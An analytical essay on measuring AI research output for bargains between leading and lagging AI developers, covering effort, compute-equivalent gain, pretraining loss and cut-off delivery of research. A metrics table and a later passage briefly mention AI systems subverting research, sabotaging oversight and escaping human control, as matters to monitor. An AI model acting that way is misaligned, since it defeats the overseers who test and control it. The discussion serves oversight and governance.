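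Some researchers dispute that returns are falling. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes a newer study, covering 45 years of patenting by American firms, that found patents per unit of research input were rising. Both findings may be right, because they concern different outputs. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. Either way, research output per unit of effort changes over time, so a fixed rate for converting researcher-years into discoveries would soon be out of date.

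Effort measures have an advantage over counts of discoveries because they include failed experiments. The OECD counts research with negative results as R&D and expects researchers to record it for others to use. But effort measures give an experiment whose failure rules out a whole line of work no more weight than an equally long one that failed because of a programming error.

### When agents do the research

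The OECD's definitions assume that people do the research. Its manual treats human input as inherent to creativity, and by convention nobody can count for more than one full-time equivalent in a year. An AI agent, a system that works through a task largely on its own, is therefore not counted as staff, and its work appears only in the company's computing costs. A company that replaced half its researchers with agents would report half as many research staff, even if it was making discoveries faster.

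Effort can also be measured in agent-hours, but the total is hard to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations of fluid motion can break down. The question had been open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) put the effort at 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each.

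The proof would not necessarily have taken a mathematician 440 years, because an agent may be much better than a person at some parts of the work and worse at others. The number of agent-hours also depends on how engineers divide the computing among agents. If OpenAI had used 5,000 agents, each running twice as fast on the same hardware, the agent-hours would have halved with no change in the amount of calculation.

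Running so many agents in parallel probably also duplicates a lot of work. If the economists' formula applied to agents with a λ of 3/4, the 10,000 agents would be worth 1,000 that never repeated each other's work, and the 440 years would shrink to 44. With a λ of 1/2, they would be worth 100, and the 440 years would shrink to 4.4. A negotiator could defend any of these three estimates.

Compute is a steadier measure than agent-hours because it doesn't depend on how many agents share the work. But a better model gets more out of the same compute, so equal amounts of compute could still produce very different amounts of research. The effective-researchers measure, which divides spending by a wage, can also miss research gains. Once agents do most of the work, the same spending buys more research when compute gets cheaper, but the measure doesn't change if wages stay the same.

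### What companies would have to report

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics to track how far AI has taken over AI research, whether this speeds up progress and whether human oversight keeps up. They also rate how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the information would be. Several of the metrics measure effort, although they were not designed to settle what one developer owes another.

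| Metric | What a company would need to provide | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI performance on research tasks | Test results, plus compute and engineering time for the tests | High | Low |
| AI, human and mixed teams compared | Expert participants and matching trials | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of oversight against sabotage | A closed copy of its research systems, and models told to misbehave | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
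| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Test results from realistic research settings | High | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance | Results at different compute budgets, perhaps with extra training runs | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI and productivity | Regular surveys | High | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A list of such decisions and a survey for each | Low to moderate | High |
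| Researchers' use of time | Time-tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Labels for AI work, with records of reviews and faults | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Monitoring and an incident log | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Staff records by team, with pay or compute budgets | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
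| Distribution of compute | Records of computing jobs, sorted by purpose | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share of research spending | Accounts that separate compute from other costs | High | Moderate |
| AI permissions | A list of what AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The metrics for time, staff, compute and capital share come closest to measuring effort. Software would track researchers' time by classifying their on-screen activity, such as writing code, designing experiments or checking an AI's output. It would miss any thinking they did away from the computer. Staff numbers are easier to collect but ambiguous, because AI may make people more valuable by taking over the tasks around them, and a company may then hire more of them.

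The capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute. A rising share may mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it may also mean that the company is training larger models or paying more for chips.

The most useful figure for an agreement would probably be how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, AI systems that work inside the company, and customers. Chan and colleagues think companies already track their compute closely to control costs, so the main task would be sorting it by purpose. This breakdown is also among the figures companies would least like to reveal. Many stopped disclosing the compute behind their initial training runs in 2024, and a rival could use the full breakdown to estimate a company's resources and how productively it uses them.

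Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would be useless for an agreement between two companies, which would need an auditor who could see each company's figures. Companies organise their research differently, so the auditor would also have to impose common categories. It would have to check the entries too, since a company might understate its use of AI to avoid government intervention.

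Accurate figures could still miss an important change. Chan and colleagues describe a situation in which AI does most of the research but has to wait for people to set its direction. Automating that task too could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### Limiting the research share of compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats the share of compute spent on research as the quantity a pacing rule would limit. The model covers the period between the same two milestones as Gan's earlier work, the second being AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the laboratory chooses how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

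A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize but has less time for safety research. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the prospects of all of them, so each bears only part of the risk it creates. A common rule would instead set the same research share for every laboratory, at the level best for them jointly. Gan compares the outcomes for three laboratories.

| Situation | Research share | Months to the final milestone | Chance of catastrophe |
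| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Separate choices, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not limit research shares.

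The common rule is so strict because a research share is only loosely related to speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress and that total compute doubles every six months. With Gan's figures filled in, the number of months T for a research share of x percent is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)).

Halving the share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1. By the same formula, doubling the period to 36 months would require cutting the share to about 3.4%. Because a laboratory's total compute grows quickly, a limit on the share doesn't limit the amount of research for long.

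The formula also shows how accurate an audit would have to be. Suppose all three laboratories report a research share of 0.06%, but each has labelled another 1% of its compute as customer service when it was capability research. The period then falls from 69 months to about 45. Sorting a large company's computing jobs to within one percentage point would be difficult even if the company were honest.

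Gan acknowledges that the laboratories in the model can't change their research shares over time, that safety effort is fixed, and that income from customers doesn't affect their decisions. Compute also grows at the same rate whatever the laboratories do, and more of it doesn't speed up safety research. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of commercial competition so that racing laboratories would settle on 50%. When Gan lowers the racing risk to 25%, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72%, twelve times as much as before. The exact limit is therefore very uncertain, though in both cases the common rule allows a far smaller research share than racing produces.

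Gan also gives every laboratory the same amount of compute. A leader with four times the laggard's compute would do four times as much research if both devoted the same share to it, so an agreement between unequal parties would also need to account for the absolute amount of compute each uses for research.

### Better for limits than for debts

Despite these faults, effort is easier to audit than results. Companies already keep payroll, R&D tax and compute records, and an auditor can check many of them without understanding the research. Outsiders may also be able to monitor some of the compute directly.

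Measuring effort is most useful for the laggard's side of the bargain. The laggard owes restraint, and a ceiling on its staff and compute makes discoveries less likely even if nobody can predict what a given experiment will find. The auditor only has to check that the laggard stayed below the ceiling. The auditor's job is harder if the laggard may continue some related research. The OECD classifies research by the expected use of its results, so a laggard could easily describe forbidden work as something else. A ceiling on all AI research would avoid that problem, but the laggard would have to give up more.

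The leader owes knowledge, and research effort is a poor measure of how much knowledge the leader has delivered. A leader that had to share the results of 1,000 researcher-years could choose the 1,000 least productive ones. If the amount it owed rose with its research spending, it would have a reason to record research as product development.

Even for the laggard, a fixed ceiling would become less strict over time, because better methods and more capable agents make each hour of research more productive. The leader's deliveries also have this effect by giving the laggard better ideas and tools to start from, so the parties would have to lower the ceiling as the sharing went on.

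## Measuring research by its results

The alternative to measuring effort is to measure what research produces. Researchers already have several ways to do this, and in late 2026 two leading AI companies published figures they would previously have kept secret.

### Counting papers and discoveries

Papers are easy to count, because each has a title and a date, but they now take very little effort to produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

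That is nearly two papers per problem, so the number of papers depends partly on how the model divided up its work. Counting problems instead of papers would avoid this, but a little progress would still count as much as a complete solution. A leader that owed its rival a hundred papers could have a model write them and keep its best research to itself.

Counts of discoveries are more useful within a single field. In an August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush use public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have sped up discovery. Such records can show a change of pace, but they don't provide a way to compare the value of finding a software flaw with that of proving a theorem. They also leave out whatever a company keeps secret, which is most of what a leader would owe under an agreement.

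### Compute saved

Compute-equivalent gain is a more promising unit because it puts very different improvements on one scale. For a given level of performance p, it is

CEG(p) = C_old(p) / C_new(p),

where C_old(p) is the training compute that the old method needs to reach p, and C_new(p) is what the new method needs. If the old method takes 10²⁴ calculations and the new one 4 × 10²³, the gain is 2.5.

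To estimate the research gain from one method to another, researchers train models with each method at several compute budgets and draw a curve of performance against compute for each. They then use the curves to compare how much compute each method needs to reach a chosen level of performance.

OpenAI used the same idea to measure progress in image recognition. AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took 3.1 units of compute to train, where one unit is a trillion calculations per second for a day. By May 2019, a newer design could match its accuracy with 0.069 units, about 44 times less, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Progress in translation was much faster. The Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a design from three years earlier, a factor of nearly four a year. Because rates differ this much between tasks, a negotiator who wanted a typical rate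 would have to choose a task first.

The formula also requires knowing how much compute a capability needed before the discovery. If no feasible amount would have been enough, the gain cannot be calculated. OpenAI's analysis measures how much less compute it later took to match AlexNet's performance, but does not try to measure how much progress AlexNet itself represented. OpenAI thought that new capabilities generally account for more of the conceptual progress than later efficiency gains do. If so, compute-equivalent gain would work worst for the discoveries that a laggard most wants.

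Better data can be mistaken for a better algorithm. A company that buys cleaner text, or has an existing model write some, may reach the same performance with a smaller training run even if its methods have not changed. Some of the compute may also have moved from the final training run to the experiments before it, which OpenAI's method does not count. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, in many cases far less. But the company emphasised that it still needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

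### A common scale for capability

Few outsiders can retrain a frontier model with last year's methods, so most estimates for the frontier come from comparing finished models. But no single test works for long, because models of different ability all score near 0% when a test is much too hard for them and near 100% when it is much too easy.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 tests to get around this. They assume that each model has a single capability c, and that each test has a difficulty d and a slope s, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve. In its usual form, and ignoring points from lucky guesses, that is

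score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

On a test with a slope of 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the test's difficulty, 98% if it is four units higher, and 99.8% if it is six units higher. The last two scores are nearly the same, so a harder test is needed to separate those models. Models that have taken both tests link the two scales. Ho and colleagues took existing scores for about 200 models and estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Epoch AI now publishes and updates a version of this, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

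They then combined the capability scores with figures for training compute, to separate improvement that came from more compute from improvement that came from better methods. A simple version of the calculation is

c = a + b × ln C + g × t,

where C is training compute and t is the date in years. If b is the benefit of more compute and g is the yearly benefit of better methods, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(g/b) each year. Ho and colleagues put this factor at around six.

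That figure is uncertain for three reasons. Developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The calculation also counts every improvement that did not come from more training compute, including better data, as a better method. Finally, it rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues call over-simplified.

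The estimate also covers models only up to November 2025, so it may already be too low. In December 2026, Anthropic said publicly, including to readers of 机器之心, that better methods had become the main source of growth in its models' capability, which is why models using fewer than 10²⁶ calculations could still lead the field. This suggests a higher estimate but doesn't provide an annual rate.

The index is too imprecise to confirm that a party has delivered a small research gain it owes. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156.2, with a confidence interval from 153.7 to 159.7. The best scores have recently risen by about 16.6 points a year, so this six-point interval covers more than four months of progress.

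Developers can also train for the tests. Ho and colleagues warn that a model can do very well on particular benchmarks without being better in general. Epoch AI found some evidence of this when it checked whether progress on four measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress sped up on three of them. It did not on the fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, possibly because developers had not focused their training on that kind of task. If an agreement listed the tests, both parties would know exactly what to train for, or what to avoid improving. New tests would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

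### Turning compute into months

A laggard would probably care less about a factor of 2.5 than about how much time it saves. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of R each year, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of G is worth

months = 12 × ln G / ln R.

At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, a method that halves the compute needed is worth 12 × ln 2 / ln 6, or about 4.6 months of progress. One that cuts compute to a third is worth about 7.4 months. Together they cut compute to a sixth, which is worth 12 months.

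Crediting methods separately works only if their gains are independent. Suppose two methods speed up the same part of training, so that together they cut compute by a factor of four instead of six. If compute requirements fall sixfold per year, that is 9.3 months of progress, but a leader credited for each method separately would have met a one-year obligation. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the methods combined gave only 7.9. At the same yearly rate, those factors correspond to 20.6 and 13.8 months.

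The parties could avoid double counting by measuring how much each method adds to those the leader has already delivered. The total would then be right, but the credit for each method would depend on the order of delivery. In the example with a combined factor of four, the method that cuts compute to a third counts for 7.4 months if the leader delivers it first and 4.6 if the leader delivers it second. The order would matter if the agreement set a deadline for part of the debt, or if it ended before the leader had delivered everything.

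The choice of R makes an even bigger difference:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (R) | Value of halving compute | Value of cutting it to a third | Value of cutting it to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 times | 15.7 months | 24.8 months | 52.1 months |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 12.0 months | 25.2 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 15.4 months |
| 12 times | 3.3 months | 5.3 months | 11.1 months |

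The lowest rate comes from image recognition in the 2010s, and the highest is hypothetical. A leader would argue for a low rate, because it would then get more months of credit for each method it handed over. If the parties agreed on a rate of sixfold a year and progress sped up to twelvefold, the leader would still receive 4.6 months of credit for a method worth only 3.3.

Converting points on a capability index into months raises the same issue. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best released model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) converts much smaller gaps between Anthropic models into weeks, using a trend of 29 points a year for the company. On that trend, 6.9 points is a lead of just under three months. It becomes five months on Epoch AI's frontier trend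 of 16.6 points a year, which Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, cites. Ivanov's own estimate for models with openly available weights is 13.3 points a year, which would make it more than six months. (The company's index and the public one may not match exactly, so these conversions are rough.)

None of these trends has been steady, either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that this reflected faster progress at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. If so, for more than a year, gaining a point on the index took different amounts of time at the two companies.

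Measuring capability in time does not solve this. METR's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agreement that counted every tenfold increase as one unit would give the leader far too much credit for going from 3 minutes to 30.

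### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two carry the same information. A loss of 0.90 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 41% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 0.75 means about 47%.

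On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's code, and argued that companies could use such figures for shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit.

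Loss has real advantages over test scores. It does not reach a ceiling as quickly as an ordinary benchmark, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. But those later stages have produced much of the recent progress, and loss leaves them out. 机器之心 gives the figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
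| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Measured by loss alone, OpenAI's research made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, although the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but was a weaker model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

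Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress is not reflected in loss in general, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a bargain that counted only improvements in loss would leave out about half of the leader's gains. The share could be larger, because such a bargain would give the leader a reason to move its research into the stages that loss does not cover.

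A developer can also easily make its loss worse on purpose. According to 机器之心, Kaplan pointed out that a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add other training objectives, and get a worse loss without weakening the finished model. Since customers don't pay for a low loss, this would barely reduce the developer's revenue. Kaplan was thinking of companies trying to stay under a limit, but a leader that wanted to report fewer research gains would have the same incentive. A company would find it harder to look weak on a capability index, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

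### What a rival could learn from the curve

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. They could also learn something about its pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

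A rival could also estimate how far OpenAI's internal models are ahead of its released ones. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November has 0.732. The difference of 0.029 represents about two months of progress at the recent pace, but almost 16 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025. The recent pace seems much more relevant, but the comparison shows that a difference in loss means little without an agreed rate of progress.

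The capability indices show no matching acceleration in early 2026, so they are not enough to decide which rate to use. One possible explanation, which Techkoll reports from METR researchers, is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer or chain of reasoning, and that improving this skill can raise test scores without changing the loss much.

A competitor would have much more trouble working out what OpenAI had discovered, because the curve does not separate better algorithms from better data or more compute. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with more compute. If so, much of the research behind the 2026 drop dates from 2024 and 2025. A loss curve shows when a company trained a model, which may be long after its researchers made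 the discoveries.

A competitor also could not simply compare OpenAI's figures with its own. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the data set and on how the text is divided into tokens. Anthropic's released models range from 0.313 down to 0.237, far below any OpenAI figure, but only because Anthropic measured them on something else. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, since newer models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov's results are reassuring on this point because they were nearly the same for code, web pages and a mixture of other material.

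An auditor could also use Ivanov's method to get comparable figures for both parties' models. Ivanov tested every model on text that appeared after its training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. OpenAI's own code would be a poor choice of test text, because the rival would want to see it.

More detailed evidence would be more informative, but also more valuable to a competitor. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A leader in a bargain would have the same objection, because showing how much research it owed might require giving away part of that research.

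### A contest where gains can be counted

Research gains are easiest to measure when everyone works on the same task with the same equipment. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text as quickly as possible. Every contestant uses eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each new record comes with the complete code, so anyone can see what changed.

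In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, published in April 2026, METR examined all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. The 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. The contest avoids the problem of overlapping gains because each record builds on the one before, so an idea that duplicates an earlier one saves no time and earns no credit.

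Even here, minutes saved are a much fairer measure than the number of records. The average record shortened training time by about 4%, but one that adopted a newly released software library made training 30% faster, and another consisted of lowering a single setting from 30 to 15.

The contest's time savings are still a doubtful guide to an idea's value. METR sorted the records by originality and found that the shallow and moderate ones together gave about a 21-fold speedup, out of a total of 31-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deep ideas and breakthroughs. One of those breakthroughs, a training algorithm called Muon, was later used in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A laggard would presumably want Muon far more than a dozen small code changes, even if those changes saved more time in the contest.

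METR also sorted the records by where each idea came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from a published paper or library produced a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and newly invented ones 1.6. A leader could likewise claim credit for applying research that its rival had already read.

The contest rewards speed, which is not quite the same as saving compute, because some records were set by making the chips do more calculations per second without reducing the number of calculations. METR cites two estimates of total progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, while Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold. Both estimate that the number of calculations needed has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Ho and colleagues' factor of six came from frontier models and a broad set of tests,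 so it doesn't contradict this lower figure, but the two would imply very different debts.

The public record also contains only ideas that worked, so it leaves out whatever contestants learned from their failures.

### Gains that grow with scale

One of METR's reservations about the speedrun is that its model is small. It has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, while frontier models are probably more than a thousand times larger. Tricks that help only small models would be useless to a laggard building large ones.

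A simple formula shows how far a small test can undervalue an improvement. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) under the old method and C^(−β) under the new one, where β is slightly larger than α. There is then some budget at which the two methods do equally well. At x times that budget, the compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = x^(β/α − 1).

If β is 10% larger than α, the gain is 1 at the break-even budget, 2 at a thousand times that budget and 4 at a million times. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the same discovery would be worth 0, 4.6 or 9.3 months of progress, depending on the budget. By the same conversion, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which is 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at another, is worth about 14 or 23 months.

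The parties would therefore have to specify a scale as well as a method. If they used the leader's largest training runs, a laggard with less compute would give something up for a benefit it could not obtain. If they used the laggard's, the leader could object that the laggard would get the rest of the benefit as soon as it bought more chips.

Testing at full scale would also be very expensive. Demonstrating a tenfold gain at the size of a frontier model would require training a model of the same ability with the old method, using ten times the compute the new method needs. Nobody is likely to spend that much on an obsolete method, so the parties would have to extrapolate from smaller runs and agree in advance on how to do it.

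## Delivering all research up to a date

Under cut-off delivery, the leader would hand over everything it had produced by an agreed date. The parties could therefore skip most of these measurements, and would not need a rate for turning compute into months or a common scale for two different methods. Stafford and Trager do not describe a procedure, but the parties would at least have to define "research product", set the date, list what existed by then, deliver it, certify that the delivery was complete and settle any disputes.

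### From definition to delivery

The definition of "all research" matters most because it determines what the leader may keep. Research produces many kinds of material, and each would be awkward to deliver for a different reason.

| Material | What the laggard could learn | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and internal reports | What the leader concluded and why | Researchers may write them months later or not at all |
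| Code | Exactly how a method works | It may run only on the leader's own systems |
| Experiment logs | Which settings the leader tried and how each performed | There are a great many, with little explanation |
| Negative results | Which ideas to avoid | Researchers seldom write them up |
| Training recipes | How to combine methods in a full-sized model | They bring the laggard close to a finished model |
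| Training data and practice tasks | What the model learned from | Bulk, and the rights of outside owners |
| Weights | Little about methods, but the whole capability | Anyone with enough hardware can run them |

A leader would probably refuse to include weights, and perhaps training recipes. A laggard would be unlikely to accept papers alone, because papers often leave out the small fixes that make a method work.

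A cut-off date can be hard to apply because research does not happen on a single day. Suppose a team has an idea in October 2025, gets a promising result in December and confirms it in a large training run the following March. If the cut-off is 31 December 2025, the leader could argue that there was no discovery to share until March. The parties could avoid this argument by applying the cut-off to records instead of discoveries. The leader would then have to deliver every file, message and log entry that existed at the end of that day, including those showing the promising result, and the laggard could confirm that result itself.

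An inventory based on records works best if the leader copies its systems on the cut-off date. If the leader waits a year, some researchers will have left and engineers may have deleted old logs to save space. The leader could then deliver the research by sending copies or by letting the laggard's staff read it at a guarded site. Sending copies is more useful to the laggard but impossible to undo.

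A senior officer of the leader would presumably sign a statement that the delivery was complete except for listed omissions, with the reason for each. Even an honest officer could not be certain that nothing else was missing at a company where thousands of people and AI agents run experiments. The officer could more easily vouch for a description of how the company had searched than for a claim that it had missed nothing.

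The parties will still disagree about whether some deliveries are good enough. One reader of a proposal for open AI research imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that the company's model has become subtly smarter, and they complain that the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did. Nobody has obviously hidden anything, so a regulator would have to decide how much detail is enough. In a private bargain, a neutral party would have to read the disputed material before deciding whether the laggard could have it.

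### Choosing the date

A single date in the past is the hardest to manipulate. If the parties sign in January 2027 and choose 31 December 2025, the leader's researchers will have done the work and kept the records without knowing that a rival would receive them. But the leader then delivers research only once. Stafford and Trager argue that a lump-sum payment can't prevent a race unless some authority enforces the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep competing. A single delivery of research has the same weakness, and may be worse, since the research also helps the laggard compete.

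A rolling cut-off gives the laggard a reason to keep its promise, because breaking it would mean losing the next instalment of research. With a delay of twelve months, the leader would have to deliver everything up to the end of January 2026 at the end of January 2027, everything up to the end of February 2026 a month later, and so on. But the leader would do all its later research knowing that a rival would eventually get it, and could change its projects and record-keeping accordingly.

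With no delay, the leader discloses research as it produces it. This prevents disputes over whether a result came before or after the date, but the leader keeps no lead in anything the rule covers.

The parties could set different delays for different kinds of research, for instance by sharing safety research immediately and more efficient training methods after a year. Someone would then have to sort each result into one category or the other, and many results would fit both.

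### What the calendar makes unnecessary

Cut-off delivery is attractive mainly because nobody has to count or value discoveries. Overlapping gains, like those that Gundlach and colleagues measured, would cause no dispute, because the leader would hand over all the improvements. The delivery would also include failed experiments, without any argument about how much each is worth.

The parties also don't have to predict which methods will prove important at large scale. If OpenAI did apply two years of accumulated research at once in early 2026, a cut-off at the end of 2025 would have covered much of that research before its value was obvious.

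The laggard also doesn't need to know what to ask for. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher who had recently led an assessment of risks at AI companies describes how hard it is to ask the right questions from outside. METR had to send the companies a questionnaire in which every item was obviously connected to the risk of AI systems escaping human control. It could not make an open-ended request such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of the researcher compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors. A laggard that had to request discoveries one at a time would have much the same problem.

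### Gaming the cut-off

The leader could delay finishing or writing up its work until just after the date. Under a rolling cut-off this achieves little, because a paper that misses one instalment is due in the next. If the parties choose a single future date, a few days' delay could permanently keep a discovery out of the agreement. If the agreement covers only finished results, the leader could also leave every project nearly complete and use what it had learned in its own models, without having to deliver any of it.

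Projects that are genuinely unfinished at the cut-off also cause problems. Suppose a training run begins in November 2025 and ends in February 2026. On 31 December the leader has code, two months of logs and a partly trained model, but no conclusion. With a single cut-off, the laggard would have to pay to finish the experiment itself or do without the answer, whereas with a rolling cut-off it would receive the answer two months later.

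A leader could also comply by delivering far too much. A large company's experiments produce more logs than people could read, and delivering them unsorted might hide an important result as effectively as withholding it. This is less of a problem than it was a few years ago, because the laggard can use AI agents to search the archive. But the agents would need explanations of the file names, abbreviations and internal tools that the leader's staff already understand.

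The most serious weakness is in the exclusions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute and how people use its models. A leader would want to exclude the same things, and it would have respectable reasons, such as its customers' privacy and other parties' copyrights.

An agreement that excludes data may leave out much of the research's value. The stages of training after pretraining depend on large collections of practice tasks and automatic graders, which a negotiator could plausibly classify as data. The lagging party would then receive the training program without the tasks and graders that made the model good.

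The leader would then have a reason to move its research into the excluded categories. Suppose work on data is excluded, and its share of the leader's gains rises from one-third when the agreement begins to two-thirds a few years later. The same amount of progress would then produce deliveries worth half as much, even if the leader handed over every file it owed. The leader could also withhold research by moving researchers to a subsidiary, contractor or product team that the definition did not mention.

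### Capture periods in patent licences

For decades, companies have used cut-off dates in patent cross-licences, in which two firms let each other use their patents. The licence covers every patent in a certain field that either firm applies for during a "capture period", so the firms do not have to list or value future inventions when they sign.

AMD and Intel's *Patent Cross License Agreement* (2009) took effect on 11 November 2009. According to AMD, it covers patents with a filing date or priority date (the date of an earlier application on which a later one relies) before 11 November 2014, five years later. The licence continues after that date until the last of these patents expires, unless one of the companies ends it sooner.

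The licence lets Intel make semiconductor products for other firms, but AMD may only assemble and test them. An AI agreement could likewise set conditions on how the laggard used a discovery. These conditions would be much harder to enforce, because someone can buy a chip and take it apart, while a training method leaves few visible traces in the finished model.

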